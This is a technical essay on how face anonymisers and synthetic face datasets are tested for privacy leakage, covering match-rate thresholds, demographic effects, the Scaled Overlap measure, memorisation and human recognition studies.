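Knoche and colleagues also matched the strangers in each non-mated pair by sex and race, which makes them harder to tell apart. The figures in the middle column include that change and barely differ from those in the first, so the loss of quality must account for most of the fall in the last column.

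These figures are accuracies, and LFW's procedure refits the threshold to the new pairs, so they don't give the FMR of a threshold carried over from ordinary LFW. They show that a recogniser can lose a quarter of its accuracy even when the identity in the picture hasn't been altered. A low TAR on blurry anonymised faces may partly measure that loss, and an attacker with a network like ST-M1 would recover some of the lost accuracy.

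A tester can separate the two effects with one more run, degrading the original photographs about as much as the anonymiser does but leaving the faces otherwise unchanged. If ArcFace's TAR falls from 0.98 to 0.40 in that run and to 0.04 with the anonymiser, the anonymiser hides identity well beyond what the degradation alone would. If TAR falls to 0.06 in the degraded run, the degradation explains nearly all of the drop.

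### One threshold for everybody

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka), covers differences between groups of people. NIST now also keeps a results page, *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025. For these tables, the testers fix one threshold per algorithm, at an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003. They then measure the FMR separately for 50 groups, defined by sex, five age bands and five regions of birth, by comparing people within the same group.

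False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent. According to NIST, an algorithm may give generally higher scores to pairs from one group than to pairs from another, for instance because its training photographs included too few people from the first group. This is the same shift as in the first table, but between groups of people instead of kinds of image. Missed matches depend much more on how the photographs are taken, for example with poor lighting for dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for tall people.

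The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes a NIST example in which the FMR is 0.001 for Black women and 0.00025 for Black men. These are 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, which must then be about 0.0001. The association, a trade body, points out that all of these rates are at or below a tenth of a per cent. That may reassure the operator of a door lock, but the ratio between the rates matters more in a privacy test. If an anonymiser had a TAR of 0.038 for everybody at this threshold, a match would be 380 times as likely for two images of the same white man as for images of two different white men, but only 38 times as likely in the same comparison for Black women. A Black woman would also be falsely matched ten times as often in searches for other Black women as a white man would be in searches for other white men.

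The evidence on anonymised faces is harder to interpret. In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) ran seven anonymisers on photo collections balanced by sex and ethnic group. Black men were among the groups that most methods hid least often. Recognisers missed Asian men more often in ordinary photographs, and anonymisers also hid them less often. But CIAGAN worked worst for white and Indian people, so no group fared worst with every method.

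For each recogniser, Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues applied the threshold with the best overall performance to all groups, and they measured protection only on mated pairs. As with the demographic comparison in *How Private is Private?*, the anonymiser's effect can't be separated from the recogniser's without each group's false match rate at that threshold.

Their absolute figures also depend heavily on the setting. CIAGAN hid only 39 per cent of faces, whereas the TAR of 0.034 reported by Maximov and colleagues implies 97 per cent. The recognisers' best thresholds on LFW corresponded to an FMR of about 0.05, fifty times the usual 0.001. The attacker also held the original photograph. The recognisers were weak, and even at an FMR of 0.1 the best of them accepted only 84 per cent of unaltered mated pairs. With the same ArcFace network, a version of k-Same hid 27 per cent of faces in one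 collection and 79 per cent in another.

### The same photograph or another one

Gafni and colleagues compared each altered photograph with a different photograph of the same person. Wu and colleagues and the October 2026 comparison of twelve anonymisers used the original photograph instead, as do *NullFace* (2025) and *Face Anonymization Made Simple* (2024). The last two papers measure the share of anonymised faces that a recogniser matches to their originals, and *Face Anonymization Made Simple* uses FaceNet as the recogniser.

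Li and Lyu (2019), in *De-identification Without Losing Faces*, ran both versions of the test with the same recogniser, from the open-source library Dlib. Their anonymiser replaces the middle of the face with a face based on one of a few consenting donors and keeps the expression. Dlib accepted 97.6 per cent of 1,000 mated pairs from LFW before alteration, and 16.5 per cent after Li and Lyu altered one photograph in each pair. When they compared each altered photograph with its own original, the anonymiser hid 67.2 per cent of the faces, so Dlib accepted 32.8 per cent, about twice the rate for the altered mated pairs.

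A little geometry shows why the original is the easier match. Let $o$ be the embedding of the original photograph, $a$ that of the altered one and $p$ that of another photograph of the same person, all of length 1. If $a$ has cosine $c_a$ with $o$ and $p$ has cosine $c_p$ with $o$, then

$$a\cdot p = c_a c_p + \sqrt{1-c_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-c_p^2}\,\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions in which $a$ and $p$ depart from $o$. If the alteration has nothing to do with the way the second photograph happens to differ, $\cos\varphi$ is close to 0 and the similarities simply multiply. With $c_a = 0.5$ and $c_p = 0.7$, the altered face has a cosine of 0.5 with its original but only 0.35 with the other photograph. At a threshold of 0.4 the recogniser accepts the first pair and rejects the second. Natural variation between two photographs does part of the anonymiser's work.

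Li and Lyu call their result puzzling, since many of the accepted faces look like different people. They suspect that Dlib relies partly on hair and the outline of the face, which their software leaves unchanged. That is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by cropping the hair out of both pictures. Their network also generates faces of only 64 by 64 pixels and enlarges them to fit, so some of the fall to 16.5 per cent may come from lost image quality. They give no FMR, so readers cannot tell how far either figure is above chance.

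The right photograph to compare with the anonymised face depends on the attacker. A stranger with a face search engine will usually have other photographs of the person, so comparison with a different photograph is the realistic test. An attacker who holds the original hardly needs a recogniser, because most anonymisers leave the background untouched and the two pictures will match on that. Comparison with the original is best treated as a stress test. A very low TAR there makes a low TAR on other photographs likely, but the reverse does not hold. CIAGAN's 0.041 in the October 2026 comparison and its 0.034 on LFW therefore measure different things, and their similarity is not a replication.

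### Faces that nobody finds

When the detector that runs before the recogniser finds no face, the tester has to decide how to score the picture. *Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (2023) defines its FaceNet re-identification rate as the share of all images in which the identity is still recognisable, so a picture without a detectable face counts as protected. The paper reports the detection rate separately, which lets a reader notice the problem.

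Pixelation shows how large the effect can be. In *FairDeFace* it hid 93 per cent of faces, the best result of the seven methods, but a detector found a face in only 46 per cent of the pixelated pictures. If the undetected faces all counted as hidden, the recogniser accepted 7 of every 46 detected faces, or 15 per cent. An attacker who can see a head in the picture can draw a box around it by hand, so a missed detection does not protect against someone patient enough to do so.

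The opposite failure is worse. When the anonymiser's own detector misses a face, the software leaves the face unaltered and the picture drops out of the score. In *FairDeFace*, CIAGAN produced an altered face for 85 per cent of the photographs and Fawkes for 72 per cent, and the failures fell most heavily on Asian women and Black men. If CIAGAN left 15 per cent of LFW's faces untouched, and FaceNet accepted those at its usual rate of 0.986, the TAR over all photographs would be

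$$0.85\times 0.034 + 0.15\times 0.986 \approx 0.18$$

or about five times the published figure. A better detector would shrink the gap. One of those that Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues tried found nearly every face in the original photographs.

The face detector's confidence threshold can change the sample. Razeghi started with 6,000 rendered images, of which the detector kept 4,481 at a threshold of 0.90 and 5,868 at 0.80. Razeghi settled on 0.80, reported both counts and the loss of 132 images, and ran all three recognisers on the same remaining pictures.

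### An audit with the threshold set on other people

Companies use general image encoders to find duplicate or doctored pictures. These encoders turn any image into a vector, much as a recogniser does with a face, but they are not trained to identify people. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people in photographs can be identified from these vectors. Its protocol is a good model for testing anonymisers.

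George and colleagues took 20 photographs each of 480 people and divided the people into three separate groups, with 320 for training the attack, 80 for setting the threshold and 80 for the test. The attack learns a transformation that brings vectors of the same person closer together. The researchers used the threshold-setting group to choose a separate threshold for each encoder and each version of the attack, then kept it fixed for the test. They repeated the test with five random divisions of each person's photographs and calculated the margins of error from the differences between those runs, because pairs that share a person or a picture are not independent.

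If a tester sets the threshold on the test pairs, the FMR matches its target by construction, which hides any drift. With a frozen threshold, the FMR on the test people can miss the target, so the tester has to measure it. Under George and colleagues' protocol, testers therefore report the achieved FMR and the raw number of false matches next to every TAR.

George and colleagues also ran ArcFace and AdaFace through the same procedure. On CelebA photographs, with a target FMR of 0.0001 and 16 photographs per person for the attack, both recognisers had a TAR of about 0.94. CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on pictures and captions, scored 0.198, and the other three encoders scored between 0.057 and 0.098. The recognisers' high scores show that the test can detect identity information when it is present. George and colleagues describe the encoders' leakage as minimal, although 0.057 is 570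 times the 0.0001 expected by chance.

The tests fall short of the protocol in places. The tables give the TARs and the numbers of pairs, but not the achieved FMRs. The CelebA test has about 6,400 non-mated pairs, so a single false match gives an FMR of 0.00016, which is above the target. The reported 15,200 mated pairs correspond to 80 people with 20 photographs each, but when the attack uses 16 of the 20, only 480 mated pairs remain. On photographs from VGGFace2, AdaFace's TAR rises from 0.315 to 0.654 when the attack gets four photographs per person instead of one. An unstable threshold could cause such a jump, and the achieved FMR would have shown whether it did.

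The audit also includes a kind of image pair that could solve Li and Lyu's puzzle. To test whether an encoder responds to the face or its surroundings, George and colleagues used software to replace the face in a photograph with a stranger's, leaving everything else unchanged. A tester could do the same with LFW photographs and have Dlib compare each result with the original. If Dlib still accepted about 30 per cent of these pairs, hair, outline and framing would explain its matches. If it accepted almost none, Li and Lyu's software must preserve some of the original face.

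### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a TAR if the paper gives the following:

- the collection that supplied the threshold, with its number of people and non-mated pairs, and whether the testers altered any of those photographs;
- the threshold itself, and the recogniser's TAR on unaltered photographs at that threshold;
- the FMR on pairs of an altered face and a stranger's photograph, with the number of false matches;
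- whether the mated pairs reuse the original photograph;
- how many photographs dropped out at each step, and how the testers scored them;
- the FMR and TAR for each group of people, if the paper compares groups.

Suppose a tester starts with 10,000 mated pairs, each made of two different photographs of the same person. The tester excludes 200 pairs because the anonymiser missed the face it should have altered, and another 100 because the recogniser's detector found no face after alteration. The recogniser accepts 388 of the remaining 9,700 pairs, a TAR of 0.04. The threshold was set on a million unaltered non-mated pairs, of which 1,000 match, an FMR of 0.001. When the tester compares a million pairs of an altered face and a stranger's face at the same threshold, 4,000 match. The FMR for altered faces is therefore 0.004, and the TAR is 10 times the FMR instead of 40 times.

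If the recogniser also accepts 98 per cent of the 200 people whose faces the anonymiser missed, that adds 196 matches and brings the share of all people who are recognisable to 5.8 per cent. If an attacker crops the 100 undetected faces by hand, that share could rise to at most 6.8 per cent.

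## When does closeness to a real face count as leakage?

The usual test counts an artificial face as a leak if it matches a real person's face above a similarity threshold. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that practically every face in nine artificial datasets is a leak by that test. They got the same result for real people whose photographs some of the generators were not trained on. A match above the threshold therefore can't be the definition of a leak.

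### Matches to people the generator never saw

Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour search over four real collections: CASIA-WebFace, WebFace4M, CelebA and FFHQ. They took their thresholds from LFW, at an FMR of 0.001. They ran the search with five recognisers (a FaceNet reimplementation, IResNet18, SwinFace, EdgeFace and TransFace) and then with the five similarities averaged.

With the averaged similarity, all or nearly all faces in each of the nine datasets had a match in CASIA-WebFace, and likewise in WebFace4M. Five of the nine datasets have no recorded connection with CASIA-WebFace. The clearest cases are SynFace and SynMulti-PIE, whose generators were trained on FFHQ's Flickr photographs and are not steered by a recogniser. All their faces matched somebody in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of film and television people, but only 76.9 and 62.7 per cent respectively matched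 somebody in FFHQ. The test therefore indicated more leakage from a collection unconnected to the generators than from the one they were trained on.

Overlap between the real collections explains some of the other cases. HyperFace's generator was trained on WebFace4M, which, like CASIA-WebFace, drew on the film database IMDb, so its training data probably included other pictures of many of the same celebrities. But overlap cannot explain a 100 per cent match rate in datasets built from Flickr photographs.

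The results also depend heavily on the recogniser. The table shows the share of HyperFace's images with a match above the threshold.

| Recogniser | CASIA-WebFace (not used) | CelebA (used) | FFHQ (used) | WebFace4M (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | 100% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 100% |
| TransFace | 100% | 57.4% | 88.1% | 100% |
| EdgeFace | 100% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Average of five | 100% | 8.8% | 42.4% | 100% |

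A tester using IResNet18 would report that HyperFace leaks almost nobody from CelebA, while a tester using EdgeFace would report that it leaks nearly everyone, even though both followed the same procedure at the same nominal FMR.

### What the size of the collection explains

The formula for searching a gallery, the number of photographs times the FMR, predicts most of these matches without any leak.

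| Collection | Photographs | Expected chance matches per generated face | Faces with a match, lowest and highest of the nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M | 4.2 million | 4,200 | 100% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 494,000 | 494 | 100% |
| CelebA | about 200,000 | 200 | 9% and 38% |
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 70 | 23% and 77% |

With 494 expected matches in CASIA-WebFace, it would be surprising if a generated face matched nobody there. The same reasoning applies to CelebA and FFHQ, but its predictions for them are badly wrong. CelebA has nearly three times as many photographs as FFHQ but produces fewer matches.

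IResNet18 matches only 0.3 per cent of HyperFace's images to CelebA, which implies that it accepts about 1.5 in every 100 million comparisons. The nominal FMR is more than 60,000 times higher. IResNet18 matches 99.9 per cent of the same images to CASIA-WebFace, which implies that it accepts at least 14 comparisons in a million. Both searches use the same generated faces, so the thousandfold difference must come from the real photographs.

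Borsukiewicz and colleagues observe that all nine datasets align worst with CelebA, which they interpret as a difference in kind between those photographs and the generated ones. Cropping may be a cause, because recognisers expect a tightly aligned crop, and if the CelebA pictures were cropped differently, they would resemble one another more than they resemble other images. Running all four collections through the same cropping software would test this. Until someone does, a low match rate against CelebA is weak evidence about privacy, which matters for HyperFace because its generator was trained on CelebA.

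### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues replace the threshold with a baseline from real photographs. For each real photograph, they measure its similarity to the most similar photograph of a different person in the same collection. They then compare these similarities with those between generated faces and their closest real photographs. Both searches cover almost the same number of photographs, so a larger collection raises both sets of similarities and the effect of size largely cancels out.

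The measure is called Scaled Overlap (SO). With $S$ for the generated dataset and $R$ for the real one,

$$\mathrm{SO}(S,R) = 100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

where $f_S$ is the distribution of the generated faces' nearest similarities, and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real photographs whose nearest stranger is less similar than $x$. In words, SO is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen generated face is closer to its nearest real photograph than a randomly chosen real photograph is to its nearest stranger. If generated faces are no closer to real people than real strangers are, SO is 50.

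Suppose four real photographs have nearest strangers at cosines of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and four generated faces have nearest real photographs at 0.28, 0.33, 0.42 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.25, the usual test counts all four generated faces as leaks. SO instead compares each generated value with each real value, for 16 comparisons. The 0.28 exceeds none of the real values, the 0.33 exceeds one, the 0.42 exceeds three and the 0.50 exceeds all four. The total is 8 out of 16, so SO is 50 and there is no excess. If the generator had copied somebody and the 0.28 were a 0.90, the total would be 12 out of 16 and SO would be 75.

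The idea comes from Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. They compared a generator's output with unseen real data to see which was closer to the training set. Makers of face datasets usually train on everything they have, so they have no unseen data to compare with. Borsukiewicz and colleagues instead use the training photographs, leaving out each person's own pictures in turn. This is a fair substitute if the name labels are right, because each person is then compared only with other people's pictures, as someone outside the training set would be.

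To try the measure out, they mixed real photographs into 100,000 HyperFace images and removed those photographs from the real collection. SO rose in a straight line with the share $p$ of real photographs:

$$\mathrm{SO}(p) = (1-p)\,\mathrm{SO}_{\text{synth}} + p\,\mathrm{SO}_{\text{leak}}$$

The straight line is expected, because SO is an average over images and the average of a mixture changes linearly with the proportions of the mixture. FFHQ was the more informative case. It has no identity labels, so the test treats each photograph as a separate person, and adding photographs from FFHQ only adds strangers. There the line ran towards 50, as it should when no identities have leaked.

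### Averaging a person's images

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also calculate SO for people instead of images. They average the embeddings of all images of one person, scale the result back to length 1, and search with these averages. The person-level scores are mostly higher, and geometry suggests why. Suppose each of $n$ images of an invented person has a cosine of $c$ with a real person, and the images otherwise differ in unrelated ways. The cosine between their average and the real person is then

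$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/n}}$$

With $c=0.2$ and 50 images, this is 0.82. EdgeFace's threshold in this test is 0.23, so it would reject each of the 50 images individually, yet their average would closely match the real person. In practice, images of an invented person also share features that the real person lacks, which lowers the figure. Still, an attacker can easily compute the average, so checking images one at a time is not enough.

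Researchers had already noticed that an identity can leak without a copied picture. In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) identified generated faces that shared a training person's identity without reproducing any training photograph. They also found that an over-represented person could be at risk even in a varied dataset. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel likewise found leaked faces with a new pose or new lighting.

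The table gives the three scores above 50 and some of those below.

| Generated dataset | Real collection | How the collection was used | SO, images | SO, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | To steer the generator | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | To train the generator | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | To train the generator | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | Not used | 26.8 | 47.6 |
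| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | To train the generator | 19.3 | 44.4 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | To train the generator | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | To train the generator | 0.2 | 0.0 |

No generator scored above 50 for a collection it had not used, so the false alarms are gone. But IDNet's 57.1 is only 9.5 points above the 47.6 that IDiff-Face scored for a collection it had not used, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues give no margin of error for either score.

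### CemiFace's real photographs

CemiFace's 93.3 comes from real photographs included in its dataset. In *CemiFace*, Sun, Patras and colleagues (2024) make each invented person from a randomly chosen photograph of a real person in WebFace4M. They compute the photograph's embedding and have the generator produce 50 images from it. They set the intended cosine between these images and the starting photograph to 0, because recognisers trained on the result performed best at that setting. They then add five copies of the starting photograph to the invented person's folder to keep its images centred on one identity.

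Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the copies as files 51 to 55 in the CemiFace folders. The standard version of the dataset has 10,000 invented people, so about 50,000 of its 550,000 images should be photographs of real people. In *Beyond Real Faces*, they had noticed repeated files in CemiFace and classed them as deliberate label noise. They had searched for the originals only in CASIA-WebFace and did not find them there.

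The copies alone could produce a high score. Even if the other 50 images had nothing in common with the real person or with one another, five copies among 55 images would give the average a cosine of about 0.58 with that person. So Borsukiewicz and colleagues removed the copies and recalculated, and they report SOs of "0.89" for people and "0.49" for images. These must be on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning 89 and 49, because that reading fits the mixture formula. Copies make up one image in eleven, so if each scores 100 and the rest average 49, the whole dataset should score 53.6, and they measured 53.7. If the rest averaged 0.49, the whole dataset would score about 9.5.

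At 89, the 50 generated images are still much closer to real people than real people are to one another. Each image looks like a stranger, as its makers intended, but together the images can be traced to the photograph they came from.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that steering a generator can leak more than training it. That holds for CemiFace, but because its generator was given a real face directly, the case doesn't show that identities pass through the recogniser's own training photographs, the route they warn about elsewhere. Sun and colleagues had also tried starting from generated faces. Recognisers trained on the resulting images averaged 91.49 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 91.64 per cent for real starting photographs, so avoiding real people would have lowered the average by about 0.15 percentage points.

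### SFace2 and IDNet

SFace2 and IDNet train their generators on CASIA-WebFace, with each person in the dataset as a class label. The generator learns what person 1 looks like, what person 2 looks like and so on, and can then produce new images for a given number. This training aims to make generated person 2 resemble real person 2, so the scores of 68.5 and 57.1 are perhaps lower than one would expect.

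Borsukiewicz and colleagues took the ten real photographs closest to each generated image and counted how many different people they showed. There were usually six to eight. One person dominated the ten for 6.6 per cent of images in SFace2 (about 70,000) and 5.6 per cent in IDNet (about 59,000). The share was 4.4 per cent for CemiFace when compared with WebFace4M, and at most 0.7 per cent for every other dataset.

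The class labels would allow a much better test than SO. If the makers kept the numbering, each generated person has one known real counterpart, and a tester could measure how often a recogniser accepts the two as a match. That would be a true acceptance rate on labelled pairs, the same measure used for anonymised faces. It would need no nearest-neighbour search, and there would be no dispute about whether the closest real face was a coincidence.

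### What an average can hide

A dataset with a score below 50 can still leak a real person's face. In a dataset of 10,000 invented people, one perfect copy of a real person raises the person-level SO by at most 0.01. SO also depends only on rank. In the example with four faces, changing the 0.50 to 0.95 leaves the score at 50, because 0.50 was already higher than every real value.

Generated faces also look somewhat different from photographs, which can hide leaks. HyperFace's image-level score against WebFace4M is 14.7. By the mixture formula, even if each copied image scored 100, more than 41 per cent of the images would have to be copies for the total to pass 50.

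Meehan and colleagues had warned that a generator can copy in one region and stray far from the data in another, so that a global average looks fine. They divided the data into clusters and ran the test in each. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) objects that even this misses copying in regions the clustering doesn't find. SO is again a single average. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that it describes datasets and not single images, and to find individual cases they still recommend checking the closest pairs by hand, with several recognisers.

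*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a generated picture as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture is less than a set fraction of its distance to the second nearest. This rule can be applied to single images and needs no fixed distance threshold. For faces, the comparison would have to be with the second nearest person rather than the second nearest picture. A generated face with cosines of 0.80 and 0.39 to its two closest people is much closer to one person than to anyone else, while one with cosines of 0.40 and 0.39 is about equally close to both. A face that resembled one training person by chance would still be counted as memorised, but most other false matches would disappear.

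Errors in the real collection distort SO in the same direction. If a collection lists one woman under two names, her nearest "stranger" is another photograph of her, and no face generated without leakage will come closer than that. If one person in ten has such a duplicate, a generator that leaks nobody scores about 45 instead of 50, which is close to DCFace's 43.4 against CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mention label noise as a reason to set the limit slightly below 50, but they don't say how far below. FFHQ has the same problem if any of its people appear twice, since the test counts each photograph as a new person.

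### A leak without a matching face

A generated dataset can reveal its origins even if none of its faces resembles a real person. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained eleven recognisers, each on a different artificial dataset, then tried to identify each one's training dataset from the embeddings alone.

The attack tries to identify the dataset a recogniser was trained on. Training pushes the people in that dataset apart, so the recogniser should spread them out more than people it has never seen. For each candidate dataset, the attacker averages the embeddings of 500 people into a centre, then measures the average cosine between that centre and the embeddings of 500 other people. The attacker scores the dataset by comparing this average with the median for the other candidates, scaled by how much those vary. The attacker then guesses the dataset with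 the lowest score, which was correct for all eleven recognisers.

The attacker then tries to identify the real photographs a generator learned from by picking the lowest-scoring of seven real collections. The pick was a true source in 6 of 11 cases, or 54.5 per cent, whereas picking at random among the seven would be right fewer than two times on average. But five of the seven are test collections that none of the generators had learned from, which leaves FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace. Choosing at random between those two would be right six times on average, and always answering "FFHQ" would be right seven times.

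Borsukiewicz and colleagues also report that the real source collections scored lower on average than the other real ones. This is also weak evidence. For *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 recognisers and compared people from the training set with outsiders. The apparent difference grew when the outsiders came from collections with different poses, ages or picture quality, because the recogniser was partly responding to the kind of photograph. The five test collections differ from FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace in the same ways. A better control would check whether FFHQ scores lower for recognisers whose training data traces back to FFHQ than for other recognisers.

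The perfect result in the first step is more reliable, because each artificial dataset was also tested as a candidate for the ten recognisers that were not trained on it. The result doesn't identify any person, but an outsider could use it to learn which artificial dataset a company used. The makers of such datasets usually publish which real photographs they started from, so an attacker would then know which collection to search for real people.

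The attack also exposes a weakness in SO. If recognisers spread out the people they were trained on, a recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace will place the people in that dataset unusually far apart. Real strangers in the dataset will look less alike to it, so the baseline will drop and generated faces will seem too close by comparison. Of the five recognisers, the FaceNet model was trained on CASIA-WebFace, and IResNet18 and TransFace were trained on Glint360K, which contains images from CASIA-WebFace according to *Beyond Real Faces*.

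Öztürk and Marcel found that the trace of training is strongest when the training set has few people. Their sets ranged from 1,000 to 206,000 people, and CASIA-WebFace, with 10,575, is towards the small end. They mainly measured how tightly each person's own photographs cluster, so the result is only indirect evidence about distances between strangers. The effect is unlikely to explain SFace2's 68.5, since datasets unconnected with CASIA-WebFace scored between 5 and 21 against it with the same recognisers. It could matter for IDNet's 57.1, and repeating the calculation without the three recognisers would show how much.

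### Retraining without the person

What people usually mean by a leak is that a face came out of the generator because a certain person's photographs went in. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Sule and colleagues turn it into a definition. For a training picture $x$ in a training set $S$, they define

$$m(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_{\phi}(x)-\log p_{\phi'}(x)\bigr]$$

where $p_{\phi}(x)$ measures how likely a generator trained on all of $S$ is to produce $x$, and $p_{\phi'}(x)$ does the same for a generator trained on $S$ without $x$. The average runs over repeated trainings, because two trainings on the same data give different generators. If $m$ is 0, including the picture made no difference. If $m$ is 4.6, including it made the picture 100 times as likely.

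To test for leakage of a person's identity, the tester would retrain the generator without any of that person's photographs and compare how many generated faces match the person before and after. Suppose a generator makes 100,000 faces, and 30 match Anna and 30 match Ben. The usual test treats Anna and Ben alike. After retraining without Anna's photographs, 28 faces still match her, so she has a common kind of face. After retraining without Ben's, only one face matches him, so about 29 of the original matches came from his photographs.

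Such coincidences do happen. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA photographs, and the models produced nearly identical faces until they began to memorise. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) had earlier run this kind of experiment on faces and bedrooms, and found that networks memorise small training sets but not large ones. The two CelebA sets shared no photographs, but they may have shared some celebrities. If the sets were drawn at random, nearly one in five people in one would also appear in the other, which is too few to explain why the models' faces agreed almost throughout.

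Copying may be hardest to detect for the people whose photographs are memorised first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that a model trained on 10,000 CelebA photographs memorised pictures with common features earlier than unusual ones. People with typical faces also have the most lookalikes, so a close match to one of them is the weakest evidence of copying.

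Retraining for each person takes far too much computation. Sule and colleagues didn't attempt it even for training sets of 128 and 1,024 small pictures. They removed the ten most memorised pictures at once and, instead of counting copies, compared the errors that models trained with and without those pictures made on them. They also tried using the curvature of the training error, meaning how sharply the error bends when a picture changes slightly, as a shortcut. On CelebA faces, curvature averaged over many pictures helped show when a model began to memorise, but the curvature of a single picture did not predict how often the model copied it.

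A design that needs fewer training runs would randomly divide the people in a collection into two halves and train one generator on each. If Anna is in one half, we can use the other half's generator to measure how often faces close to hers turn up when she is not in the training data. Two training runs would cover everyone, but the comparison would be less exact because the other people in the training data would also differ. The split has to apply to every set of photographs the generator uses, including any it starts from when making new faces. CemiFace, for example, started from WebFace4M photographs of 10,000 people, and removing a person from CASIA-WebFace would not have removed those photographs.

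Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that convincing evidence needs a false positive rate, which is how often the same match would occur with a model that had not seen the data. People who suspect that a generator has copied them cannot measure this rate, because they rarely know the full training set and cannot retrain a large model. One of the paper's remedies is to plant special examples, known as canaries, in the training data. The makers of a face generator could photograph 200 volunteers and train on 100 of them chosen at random. If the finished generator's faces match the included volunteers 40 times and the excluded ones 38 times, it has leaked little. If the counts are 40 and 3, it has leaked, and the 3 matches estimate how many of the 40 were due to chance.

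Zhang and colleagues also accept as proof extraction, where a model reproduces its training data. Files 51 to 55 in CemiFace are an even clearer case, since each is an exact copy of a WebFace4M photograph, which no generator would produce by chance.

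## Does a machine match stand for a person being identifiable?

A true acceptance rate (TAR) describes a recogniser's decisions about pairs of photographs, but papers use it as evidence of whether anybody could identify the person in a picture. Wei and colleagues define face de-identification as a change after which neither a recogniser nor a human observer can recognise the person, but they note that most methods assume the adversary is a recogniser. A low TAR doesn't show whether a human observer could recognise the person. It also doesn't account for clues outside the face, such as clothes, a room or a companion.

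### Faces made for friends to recognise

PerceptFace, one of the tools that Guo and colleagues attacked, is designed to stop face-recognition systems from identifying a person while keeping the face familiar to friends. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*) trained it to avoid visible changes, especially around the mouth and eyes.

Wang and colleagues compared each altered face with its original at a false match rate of 0.001. Four recognisers, one of them a FaceNet, accepted between 1.1 and 9.3 per cent of the altered faces. Amazon's commercial recogniser accepted none, and Face++ at most 1 per cent. The researchers then showed 30 people sets of nine photographs and asked them to pick out every picture of a certain celebrity. Each set held three pictures of the celebrity, one of them altered. People who knew the celebrity picked the altered picture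 in 513 of 564 answers (91 per cent).

The 91 per cent figure is probably too high. The photographs mostly showed the upper body, with hair and clothes unchanged. Wang and colleagues don't report how often participants picked the wrong people, so a participant who selected all nine pictures would count as a success. They also give no rate for unaltered pictures. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 91 per cent and a true acceptance rate of a few per cent.

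Tools that add faint noise to the pixels leave the face looking even closer to the original, but they do worse against machines. In the same tests, Fawkes, one such tool, hid 58 per cent of the VGGFace2 faces from FaceNet but 0.4 per cent from another recogniser, IRSE50. *PerFace* (2025) notes a similar disagreement between people and machines in face swapping, where people may still see the original person in a face that the recogniser identifies as someone else.

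### Viewers who know the person

People's ability to recognise an altered face depends heavily on whether they know the person. *Learning to Anonymize Faces for Privacy Preserving Action Detection* (2018) reports a study with ten viewers. When they judged whether two altered faces showed the same person, they were right 53.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. When they were shown altered faces of celebrities, they correctly named 19.75 per cent of those they knew. Guessing would not produce that many correct names, so the naming task revealed a privacy leak that the matching task had missed.

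In 1999, *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* tested how familiarity affects face recognition. Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed security-camera clips of university lecturers to three groups of 20 people: the lecturers' own students, students from other departments, and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service. Participants then looked at good photographs of people and rated how sure they were that each one had appeared in the clips. The lecturers' students were very accurate. The other two groups did much worse, and the police did no better than the students who had never met the lecturers.

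This makes a study with strangers a weak test of privacy. Burton and colleagues report that strangers who had to find a person among ten photographs were wrong about a quarter of the time, even with good pictures taken on the same day. An anonymiser that reduces such viewers to chance has therefore been tested on people who were not very good at the task to begin with. The same doubt applies to Gafni and colleagues' line-up of five lookalikes if the observers did not know the show.

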